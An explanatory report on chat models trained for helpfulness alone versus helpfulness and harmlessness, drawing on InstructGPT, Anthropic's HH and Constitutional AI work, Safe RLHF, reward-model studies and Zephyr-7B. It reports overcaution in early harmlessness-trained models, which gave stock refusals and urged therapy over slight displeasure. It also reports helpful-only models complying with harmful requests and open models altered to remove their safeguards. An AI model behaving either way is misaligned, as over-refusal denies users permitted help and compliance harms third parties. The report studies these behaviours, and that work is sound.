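# Chat models trained for helpfulness alone: open models without harmlessness training

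## What does it mean to train a chat model for helpfulness alone?

A helpful-only model is a chat model trained to do what the user asks, without also being trained to decline requests that could cause harm. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic normally add harmlessness training, which rewards a model for not assisting with harm, often by declining. Some developers of open models have left this training out. The clearest documented case is Zephyr-7B, which Hugging Face published in 2023.

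A chat model trained for helpfulness alone is rewarded only for being helpful. Its developers put no separate signal against harm into the example answers or the scores. The model may still occasionally refuse a request, for reasons its developers didn't plan.

### From text predictor to chat model

Every chat model starts as a base model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model may continue a request instead of answering it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example, chosen as an illustration, in which the prompt asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. OpenAI's base model GPT-3 continued with three more instructions to write stories, none of them about frogs. Those instructions could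 plausibly follow a writing exercise on a web page, but they don't help someone who wanted the story.

The same work described the procedure that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts, in a step called supervised fine-tuning. This teaches the model the form of a reply, but an example answer doesn't show which of two other answers is better.

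For that the researchers needed preference data: prompts with two answers, one of which a person or a model has marked as better. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and since a ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, each prompt gave between six and 36 comparisons. From the rankings on 33,000 prompts the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chat model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the chat model towards higher scores. In its basic form the algorithm maximises the average of

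r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability the model in training assigns to that answer, and π₀ is the probability under the supervised model. The second term, weighted by β, penalises drift from the supervised model. Without it, training can push the chat model towards answers that score well only because the reward model is imperfect.

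Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, the supervised and reinforcement learning runs together used less than 2 per cent of the computation that went into pretraining GPT-3. Small teams can make chat models largely because this extra training takes so little computation and someone else has already paid to pretrain the base model.

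The training stages still come in the same order, though what they contain has changed. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code along with its models. The Olmo team trained the base on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then added two shorter stages, one for particular skills and one for long documents. They then used supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks with checkable answers. DPO trains the chat model directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, base training took about 47 days and everything afterwards about nine. The team deliberately mixed instruction data into the later part of base training, which blurs the boundary between the two a little. A current base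 model may have been trained on a good deal of chat-like text before its chat training begins.

### The reward model and its loss

A reward model learns from pairs. For each pair, training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry statistical model of paired contests, in which the difference between two scores determines the odds that one side wins. Askell and colleagues write the same loss as log(1 + e^(r(bad) − r(good))) in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021).

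Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, which amounts to predicting that a person will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chose B, the gap counts as −1 and the loss rises to about 1.31. The larger error also produces a larger correction, since the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a size of 0.73 in the second case and 0.27 in the first. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to predict which answers the people comparing them would pick.

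In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the choices reward models predicted with the choices people actually made. They found that models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. For example, when these models gave a response a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, people chose it close to 73 per cent of the time.

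The formula has no term for harm or helpfulness. The "chosen" response is the one that people judged better using the criteria in their instructions, so a developer who changes those instructions gets a different chat model with the same formula.

### Where helpfulness and harmlessness part

The usual terms for what makes a model "better" come from Askell and colleagues, who call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues take this to mean that a helpful model helps the user solve the task, an honest one does not make up information or mislead the user, and a harmless one does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. In practice, helpfulness and honesty often go together. When Bai, Jones and colleagues collected helpfulness comparisons, they told their workers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to pick the more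 helpful and honest answer. Helpfulness-only training can therefore include some pressure towards honesty, but it does not include harmlessness.

For most requests, a judge of helpfulness and a judge of harmlessness have no reason to disagree. If someone asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm about a career, a specific, thoughtful list helps them more than a vague one and harms nobody.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. One answer complies, and another declines, explaining that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The first answer is better if judged only by how well it serves the user, but the second is less harmful. A score for the user's satisfaction leaves out the interests of the neighbour, who isn't part of the conversation.

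The earlier numbers show how this disagreement affects training. Suppose the reward model initially scores the refusal 2 and the compliant answer 1. If the people comparing answers chose the refusal, the loss is 0.31 and the scores change little. If they chose compliance, because their instructions said to reward help, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the compliant answer's score and lowers the refusal's. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model toward the answer that now scores higher. This process can produce a model that assists with break-ins even if no one involved wants one. *Constitutional AI* says that helpfulness tends to increase harmfulness "since models are willing to obey pernicious requests". At the opposite extreme, an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless.

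Many requests fall between the two examples. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a post from August 2025, opens with a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The same question could come from someone preparing for a public holiday, working on a school project, or building explosives. OpenAI responded with a form of safety training in which the model tries to help as much as its safety limits allow, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. *We Need An Adaptive Interpretation* (2025), a position paper on the three criteria, likewise argues for applying them according to context. Harmlessness training therefore need not mean training a model to refuse, though refusals are the easiest part of it to count.

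InstructGPT is a useful early example because Ouyang and colleagues were open about what they prioritised. When the criteria conflicted, they put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They reported that the models mostly followed instructions even when doing so could lead to real-world harm. Because training had made it more obedient, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size when prompted to be as biased as possible. The researchers argued that harm depends on how outputs are used, since toxic text can, for example, be used to train a filter that detects toxicity.

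Bai, Jones and colleagues fairly describe InstructGPT as having had no harmlessness training, but it was not a pure case of training for helpfulness alone. OpenAI had screened its contractors partly for their ability to spot harmful text, and the contractors could consider biased or toxic language when judging an answer. Because people's scruples affect how they rate helpfulness, helpfulness-only training is defined by the absence of a *separate* signal against harm, though some signal may still enter through the helpfulness ratings.

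### Four kinds of model that are easily confused

People use words like "uncensored", "unaligned" and "helpful-only" for models that were made in quite different ways. All of them may produce harmful text on request, and an outsider often cannot tell from a single answer how a model was made.

A base model has had no chat training, so nobody has taught it to comply with requests or refuse them. Developers often publish the base model alongside the finished chat model. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how later training changes language models, could compare the two versions of Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, because both were available. The developers of Olmo 2 also released a copy of the model after each training stage, so researchers can see at which stage a behaviour appears.

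A chat model trained for helpfulness alone has had supervised fine-tuning, and usually preference training, to make it do what users ask, but no harmlessness training. Examples include the "helpful" models in *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and Zephyr-7B. The rest of this report mainly covers openly released models of this kind.

Other models learned to refuse harmful requests but lost that behavior when someone altered them after release. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports on a Palo Alto start-up that sells a version of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, without many of its usual safeguards. The company told Wright that its models still will not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model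 Risk Management* (2026), there are thousands of openly available text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Finally, laboratories keep helpful-only versions of their models for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions a version that exists during training and has no safeguards, and outside testers may receive models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Helpful-only versions are useful because a refusal gives some evidence of a model's willingness but very little of its ability. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign, the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version attempted the task and fell well short of running an autonomous operation.

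A laboratory version can also differ in how it was trained. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, used a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. Its training data was filtered to remove safety-relevant questions and refusals, and further training then rewarded the model for answering every query. This goes further than leaving out harmlessness training, because it rewards the model for complying with any harmful requests that come up. An open developer who trains on ordinary helpful conversations may never show the model such a request.

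A model whose refusals someone removed may keep other effects of its earlier harmlessness training. Results from such models are therefore weak evidence about Zephyr and its relatives, which never had that training, even when both kinds of model decline a similar share of test requests.

### Open weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training. To use the model, a person needs only the weights and the code that runs them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish open-weight releases, which provide the final model, from fully open ones, which also provide the training data, the code and the intermediate versions. The difference matters here because the weights don't show whether harmlessness data was used in training. An outsider can test a model for refusals, but needs the data or a truthful description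 of it to learn why the model does or doesn't refuse.

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, add a filter or replace the model quickly. Much of a product's safety can come from outside the weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights, but Fable adds safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A downloaded copy of the weights would not include those safeguards.

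A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control permanently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people who have the weights can study, modify and share them, and run them on their own machines, so the developer can no longer switch the model off. Deleting the original download page does not remove existing copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can also fine-tune, rehost and redistribute a model beyond the developer's sight or influence.

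A developer who releases an open model without harmlessness training can later publish a version that has it. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such a fix works only if downstream users choose to adopt it, and someone who picked the older model because it does not refuse requests has little reason to switch.

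## How does it differ from training for helpfulness and harmlessness together?

Helpful-and-harmless (HH) training follows the same steps as helpfulness-only training, but adds a second set of preference data in which the less harmful answer is preferred. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on some requests, so developers also have to decide how much weight to give each. Anthropic's 2022 experiments show the difference most directly, because Bai and colleagues trained both kinds of model by the same method and had paid workers compare them.

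### Two collections with opposite instructions

The workers chatted with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

For the helpfulness data, workers asked the model for advice, information or help with a piece of writing, and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For the harmlessness data, they red-teamed the model, trying to provoke it into using abusive language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. When training the reward model, the researchers counted a red-teamer's pick as the worse reply of the pair.

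The instructions also tended to make helpfulness conversations improve as they went along, because each turn built on the better reply, and red-teaming conversations get worse. Bai and colleagues wanted workers to be able to exploit the model's weaknesses fully, but later advised other developers not to collect harmlessness data this way.

They gathered the comparisons in three rounds, using better models each time.

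| Model that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Initial model, showing the best of several replies as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained by reinforcement learning, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

Helpfulness therefore supplied nearly three-quarters of the data for the final HH model. The helpful-only model used the helpfulness column alone.

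Anthropic mostly left workers to decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Their choices were noisy, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63 per cent of the time. The longer instructions for the helpfulness task did include one rule about harm, which was that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour and should politely refuse a "highly inappropriate" request. The training data for Anthropic's helpful-only model therefore encouraged refusal a little, and a model trained without that rule might differ more from an HH model than Anthropic's did.

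### What a reward model learns from half the data

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to see how much the two goals conflict. They kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and raised the helpfulness share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Then they tested each reward model on held-out comparisons of both kinds.

Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did significantly worse than chance on the other kind. Guessing would pick the better of two replies half the time, so a score well below half means the model has learned a consistent rule that favors the worse reply. A reward model trained on helpfulness therefore preferred the more harmful reply in most of the red-teaming comparisons, as the earlier wifi example would suggest.

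Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data could do well on tests of both. Bai and colleagues suggested that these models may first classify a conversation as ordinary or harmful and then score the reply on that basis. The conflict between the two goals was smaller in larger models. When the researchers multiplied the weight on harmlessness errors by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in their smallest reward model, which had 13 million parameters, and by 1.5 per cent in the largest, which had 52 billion. The conflict is partly due to limited capacity, because a small model has more trouble telling a reasonable request from a harmful one.

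### The two chat models compared

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used 137,000 prompts from the collected conversations and 369,000 that a language model had written in the same style. Workers then chatted with two finished models at once and chose between their replies at every turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Only the differences between scores matter, and a lead of 100 points means workers pick the higher-rated model about 64 per cent of the time.

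Workers preferred the helpful-only model to the helpful and harmless (HH) model when they judged helpfulness alone. They also found the helpful-only model far easier to provoke into harmful replies.

Another comparison makes the result for helpfulness less clear. Anthropic hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant, then asked workers to choose between the writers' answers and the models' answers to the same prompts. Workers preferred the HH model's answers to the writers' 56 per cent of the time, and the helpful-only model's 51 per cent of the time. The researchers attributed this reversal of the helpfulness ranking to the writers' prompts, which differed from what workers usually asked and often seemed easy to the researchers. If a change of prompts can reverse the ranking, the loss of helpfulness from HH training was probably modest. The researchers reported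 no such reversal for harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues also found that HH training lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning for models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and slightly raised them for larger models. They compared HH models with models that had no reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how much of the small models' loss came from harmlessness training rather than helpfulness training.

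### Why the combined model overreacted

Earlier in the project, many of the HH-trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure about anything. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough.

They thought this happened because harmlessness, as they had measured it, was much easier to learn. A model can score very well on red-teaming prompts by recognising a harmful request and replying with something like "I can't answer that." Helpfulness has no such shortcut, since answering a tax question well requires knowing about tax. The reward scores fitted this account. The chat model's replies to red-teaming prompts scored at the very top of the range found in the workers' data, while its replies to helpfulness prompts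 stayed in the ordinary part of the range.

The way the data was collected made the problem worse, because red-teamers always continued from the more harmful reply. After the first turn, the data contained almost no examples of a good response to someone pressing for something harmful. A chat model could learn from it what to avoid, but not how to explain why a request is harmful or talk the person out of it. The researchers called a model with those skills a "hostage negotiator".

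The researchers responded by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which they described as a partial solution. As the final HH model trained, it got no better at assigning a higher probability to the less harmful of two replies in held-out red-teaming conversations, and they suspected the large share of helpfulness prompts was responsible.

They expected a fuller solution to come from new data in which workers choose the best available reply to a harmful request. But this data was awkward to collect. In early trials, workers had to provoke harm while rewarding the least harmful answer, which sometimes confused them and led to mistakes.

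In 2022 the researchers found such exaggerated replies by reading what their models wrote. Developers now have over-refusal benchmarks that would detect them.

Bai and colleagues also tested a way to block harmful requests without changing the chat model's training. They recorded the model's internal activity on helpfulness prompts and measured how far the activity on each new prompt departed from the usual pattern. Without any harmful examples, this measure was higher for a red-teaming prompt than for a helpfulness prompt about 85 per cent of the time. Ten harmful examples raised this to 94 per cent. Such a filter is not part of the model's weights, so a downloaded model would not include it.

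### Adding harmlessness to a helpful-only model

Later in 2022, Anthropic started with a helpful-only model and trained it to be harmless. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues replaced human judgements of harm with those of a language model guided by a short list of written principles. People still supplied all the judgements of helpfulness.

The researchers gave red-teaming prompts to a helpful-only model, whose answers were often harmful. They then asked the model to criticise its answer according to one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and to rewrite the answer to address the criticism. They repeated this until they had four revisions for each prompt. Both answers about a neighbour's wifi in the previous section came from this exercise. The helpful-only model complied at first, then declined when the researchers asked it to rewrite its answer to remove anything harmful.

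A helpful-only model can therefore recognise much of the harm in a text when asked, but its training did not teach it to look unasked. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The researchers scored the revisions with reward models trained on human choices. Each revision scored higher than the last for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness, so the two goals conflicted even across drafts of the same answer.

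The researchers then trained a fresh base model to imitate the revised answers. They used about 183,000 red-teaming prompts, most of them written by a language model. To keep the new model useful, they also trained it on the helpful-only model's ordinary answers to about 135,000 helpfulness prompts. In the workers' comparisons, this intermediate model was both less harmful and less helpful than the helpful-only model.

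In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the intermediate model wrote two answers to each red-teaming prompt, and a separate language model judged which was better according to one of the principles. This produced about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers combined them with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a single reward model on both sets, and used it to train the final chat model. This stage was the same as ordinary HH training, except that the harmlessness labels came from a language model instead of people.

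Workers rated the final model as more harmless than an HH model trained entirely on human labels. The researchers found that it was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections to harmful requests. With too much training, however, some models scolded the user or added the same reassuring phrases to most sensitive answers.

*Constitutional AI* also has some of the best evidence on how continued helpfulness-only training affects a model. The researchers chose 64 red-teaming prompts, sampled 256 answers to each, and used a trained model to score the answers' harmfulness from 0 to 4. The helpful-only model's answers became more harmful during training, while those of the HH models became less harmful. Workers' comparisons also showed the helpful-only model becoming more harmful, and the researchers thought this was probably because it grew more willing to help with dangerous tasks.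 The set of prompts was small, and they warned that the scores might not be well calibrated, but the trend is consistent with the results of the mixture experiments.

A figure for how much safer an HH model is than a helpful-only one means little unless we know what the judges counted as a good refusal. In *Constitutional AI*, the helpful-only and HH models trained on human labels were much closer in harmlessness than in earlier experiments. The researchers suspected that the main cause was their new instructions to the workers who judged the replies. Workers now had to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, which lowered the scores of HH models that relied on stock refusals. The researchers had also hired different workers and improved their base models.

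### A reward, a cost and the weight between them

In Anthropic's experiments with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a single reward model combined the two goals, and the proportions of the data implicitly set the balance between them. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University made the balance explicit in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm.

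The data labellers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and financial crime, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two rankings were independent, so a detailed, well-organised answer to a terrible question could rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness.

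From the helpfulness rankings the team trained a reward model, which gives each answer a score R. From the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks they trained a cost model, which gives it a score C. A reward score has meaning only in comparison with another reward score, but the cost has a meaningful zero: above zero the model classifies the answer as harmful, and below zero as safe. Training then favours answers with a high value of

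R − λC

where λ, a number that is never negative, sets how much harm counts against help. At λ = 0 the cost disappears from the formula and only R remains, which is helpfulness-only training.

An invented example shows what λ does. Suppose someone makes a plainly harmful request. Complying has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1.5. Refusing has a reward of −0.5, since it gives the user nothing, and a cost of −1. The combined scores are

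comply: 2 − 1.5λ

refuse: −0.5 + λ

The refusal scores higher once 2.5λ is greater than 2.5, that is, when λ exceeds 1.

Now suppose someone asks a safe question on a sensitive subject, such as the side effects of a common sedative. A good answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −0.2. The cost model classifies it as safe, but only just. The same stock refusal still has a reward of −0.5 and a cost of −1, so the combined scores are

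answer: 2 + 0.2λ

refuse: −0.5 + λ

Here the refusal wins when 0.8λ is greater than 2.5, or when λ exceeds 3.125.

| λ | Harmful request: comply / refuse | Sensitive but safe question: answer / refuse | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 / −0.5 | 2 / −0.5 | Complying with both |
| 2 | −1 / 1.5 | 2.4 / 1.5 | Refusing the harmful request only |
| 4 | −4 / 3.5 | 2.8 / 3.5 | Refusing both |

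With λ between 1 and 3.125, training favours the behaviour most people would want. Below that range, the model complies with harmful requests. Above it, the model treats anything sensitive as a danger, as Anthropic's early models did. At λ = 0, compliance with the harmful request scores 2.5 points higher whether the request's harm score is 1.5 or 150.

The width of the useful range depends on how accurate the scores are. If the cost model wrongly gave the answer about sedatives a cost of 0.5, refusing would score higher than answering once λ passed about 1.67, and the range would shrink to less than a third of its width. A better refusal lowers the bottom of the range. If declining the harmful request with an explanation and a safer suggestion earned a reward of 0.5 instead of −0.5, it would score higher than complying at any λ above 0.6. The less a user loses when the model declines, the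 less pressure a developer needs to make it decline, which is the practical value of Anthropic's "hostage negotiator".

Dai and colleagues set a limit on the average cost of the model's answers and let λ adjust during training instead of picking it by hand. The update multiplies λ by e^(αλJ), where J is the amount by which the recent average cost exceeds the limit and α is a small constant. λ therefore grows when answers are too harmful on average and shrinks when they are within the limit. Because the limit applies to the average, a few very harmful answers can pass if enough others are very safe. The team had wanted a limit on every answer but judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

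The comparison models were trained with seven fixed weights on the harmlessness penalty, ranging from 0.01 to 100. Very low weights made the model more helpful but less harmless, and very high weights did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as a λ that adjusted during training. None of the weights was zero, but at 0.01 the penalty hardly counts, so the result is close to helpfulness-only training.

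The team began with Alpaca-7B, which had supervised fine-tuning on 52,000 instructions and answers but no preference training. After three rounds of their method, the share of its answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent. Many of the test prompts were written to provoke harm, so neither figure describes ordinary use. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons. Alpaca-7B had no preference training for helpfulness either, so this gain does not show that harmlessness training makes a model more helpful.

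Asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately also made the labelling more consistent. Labellers agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time about helpfulness and 66.5 per cent about harmlessness, but only 61.7 per cent when asked for one overall preference. Training on the overall preferences improved helpfulness notably and harmlessness much less. Any training against harm that comes from labellers' own scruples is therefore probably weak.

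### What happens inside the reward model

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict inside the reward models themselves. They used the preference data that Anthropic had published from its 2022 experiments to train reward models from six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the newer SmolLM2 family. They trained each model separately for helpfulness, for harmlessness, and for both, with three random seeds per objective, which gave 54 reward models.

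They tested these reward models on pairs and groups of answers from three public benchmarks, sorted into 17 tests of helpfulness and eight of harmlessness. The figures below, from five of these tests, show the percentage of cases in which the reward model gave the better of two answers the higher score. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | What the better answer does | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | Both |
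|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | Follows an ordinary instruction well | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| XSTest, should respond | Answers a safe question that sounds dangerous | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| XSTest, should refuse | Declines an unsafe request | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| Refusals Dangerous | Declines a dangerous request | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | Follows the instruction given, not a similar one | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |

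The first four rows show the same pattern Anthropic found, but on tests it did not design. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone almost never preferred refusing a dangerous request, while one trained on harmlessness alone almost never preferred answering a safe question that merely sounded alarming. Reward models trained on both kinds of data scored in between on most of the harmlessness tests.

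Tanwar and Atanasova measured how much performance is lost when the two goals are combined. Their measure, which they call retention, is the share of cases the combined reward model got right out of those that at least one of the two specialised reward models got right. Retention averaged 0.567 on the helpfulness tests and 0.6225 on the harmlessness tests. In the best cases it reached 0.96 for ordinary instructions and 0.87 for refusing offensive requests, but it was below 0.25 on some of the trickier tests.

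These averages make the loss look larger than it was. Suppose two specialised models disagree about all of 100 pairs. One of them must be right each time, so together they get all 100, partly through rules that are useless elsewhere. A combined model that gets 60 right then has a retention of 0.6, even if neither specialist did any better. Measured directly, the difference in accuracy is smaller. Averaged over the 17 helpfulness tests, the reward models trained on helpfulness alone were right about 51 per cent of the time and the combined ones about 50 per cent. On the eight harmlessness tests, the combined models averaged about 61 per cent, against 71 per cent for those trained on harmlessness alone and 31 per cent for those trained on helpfulness alone. In these experiments, adding harmlessness data barely reduced accuracy on the helpfulness tests and doubled it on the harmlessness tests.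 The combined models lost more accuracy on the harmlessness tests, mainly because they failed to prefer some refusals.

The last row of the table gives results for four adversarial tests from a benchmark called LLMBar, in which the rejected answer looks good but doesn't do what the instruction asked. Surprisingly, reward models trained on harmlessness picked the right answer between 64 and 74 per cent of the time, compared with between 21 and 41 per cent for those trained on helpfulness. The harmlessness-trained models also did somewhat better on tests of factual accuracy, staying on topic and following precise instructions. Tanwar and Atanasova concluded that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to fool with superficially helpful answers.

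The same models may instead have simply learned to mark down eager, fluent answers. That would help them on LLMBar, where such answers are traps, and hurt them on AlpacaEval Easy, where the better answer is usually the more polished one. They scored only 17.8 per cent on AlpacaEval Easy. On LLMBar's ordinary, non-adversarial comparisons they scored 44 per cent, slightly below chance, which also fits this explanation better than a real skill at reading instructions. The result does show that helpfulness-only reward models of this size can be misled by an answer that only looks helpful.

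To find where the two goals conflict, the researchers examined individual neurons, the units that make up each layer of the network. For each reward model, they selected the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest average activity on that model's own kind of data. About half of the neurons selected for helpfulness or harmlessness appeared in both groups, compared with 30 per cent for neurons chosen at random from the same layers.

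They then switched off neurons in the combined reward models. Switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on the harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on the helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one group lowered it by 0 to 1.2 points. The shared group is roughly twice the size of either other group, which would explain some of the difference but probably not most of it.

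The shared neurons appear to carry conflicting information depending on the training data, rather than knowledge that both goals need. The researchers copied the neurons' activity from specialised helpfulness and harmlessness reward models into the combined one and recorded whether accuracy rose or fell. They scored a test +1 if copying from each model changed accuracy in the same direction, and −1 if the directions were opposite. On the harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.5, while randomly chosen neurons averaged +0.375. On the helpfulness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.039, which is too close to zero to support the claim.

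These reward models are all small. The largest has 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Anthropic's biggest model in 2022, and Anthropic had already found that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness eases as models grow. Tanwar and Atanasova's results tentatively suggest the same trend. On held-out comparisons from Anthropic's data, the smallest SmolLM2 model lost about six percentage points of accuracy when it was trained on both goals, and the largest lost about one. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend.

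The study also used only one dataset. In the harmlessness half, workers always continued the conversation from the worse reply, so some of the measured conflict may come from how the data was collected rather than from harmlessness in general. The study trained no chat models, so it cannot show how much of the conflict would appear in replies to users. It also did not examine models trained with DPO.

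## How was Zephyr-7B trained, and what did its developers say about safety?

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released Zephyr-7B in October 2023. In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues wanted a small model with good "intent alignment", meaning that its answers fit what the user wants. The term does not cover harm to other people. The team published its data and code along with the weights, so outsiders can check much of its work.

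Zephyr-7B's developers called their team H4, short for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy". They worked mainly on the model's helpfulness and gave some attention to its honesty. They released an alpha version and then a beta version, which the paper describes.

### Mistral 7B and UltraChat

Zephyr started as Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters from the French company Mistral AI. Tunstall and colleagues considered it the best base model of its size, and it matched a 34-billion-parameter model on many tests. They didn't know what text Mistral AI had trained it on, so nobody outside the company could tell how much harmful material that text contained, or how many examples of an assistant declining a request.

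The team trained Zephyr-7B by distillation, in which a more capable "teacher" model supplies the training data for a smaller "student". The stages were much the same as for InstructGPT, with example answers first and preference data second, but the team used other language models to write and compare answers instead of hiring contractors as OpenAI had.

The example answers came from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing made it using two copies of ChatGPT, one playing the user and one answering. The copy playing the user tended to switch to the assistant's role, so the researchers told it to adopt various personalities. They also deleted excessively polite lines such as "Thank you" to make the simulated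 users more realistic.

The conversations cover three kinds of task. In the first, the user asks about the world. ChatGPT proposed 30 broad topics from daily life, split each into 30 to 50 subtopics and wrote questions about them. The researchers added questions about 10,000 people, places and things that often appear in Wikipedia. In the second, the user asks for a new piece of writing, such as an email or a play. In the third, the user asks for an existing text to be summarised, translated or rewritten. Ding and colleagues did not set out to collect harmful requests, so conversations in which a user presses for something dangerous are probably rare.

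Tunstall and colleagues first trained Mistral 7B on all of UltraChat. The model often got capital letters wrong, and it opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation errors, which affected about 5 per cent of the data, and then applied several filters to focus on helpfulness and remove the unwanted replies. That left about 200,000 conversations, or 14 per cent of the original set.

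The student model probably learned the stray disclaimers from ChatGPT's responses. ChatGPT's refusals would have entered the data in the same way, and a filter for disclaimers may also catch refusals, since the two can share wording. The team did not list the filters' exact terms in the paper, so it is unclear how many of the deleted conversations contained a refusal.

### UltraFeedback: four answers and four scores

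The team used preference data from UltraFeedback, a dataset that researchers at Tsinghua and elsewhere had just released. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it from 63,967 prompts drawn from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and 10,000 came from UltraChat.

For each prompt, four models chosen at random from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B, and included Meta's Llama2-Chat models, which had harmlessness training. Each model first received a short principle to follow, such as being truthful or admitting uncertainty, which made the answers more varied.

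GPT-4 then read all four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- instruction-following
- truthfulness
- honesty, which here means expressing the right amount of certainty
- helpfulness

UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used to train Zephyr-7B, did not rate responses for harmlessness. Cui and colleagues, who built the dataset, wrote that they "did not add safety-oriented conversations intentionally" and warned that models trained on it could still behave unethically if someone prompted them to.

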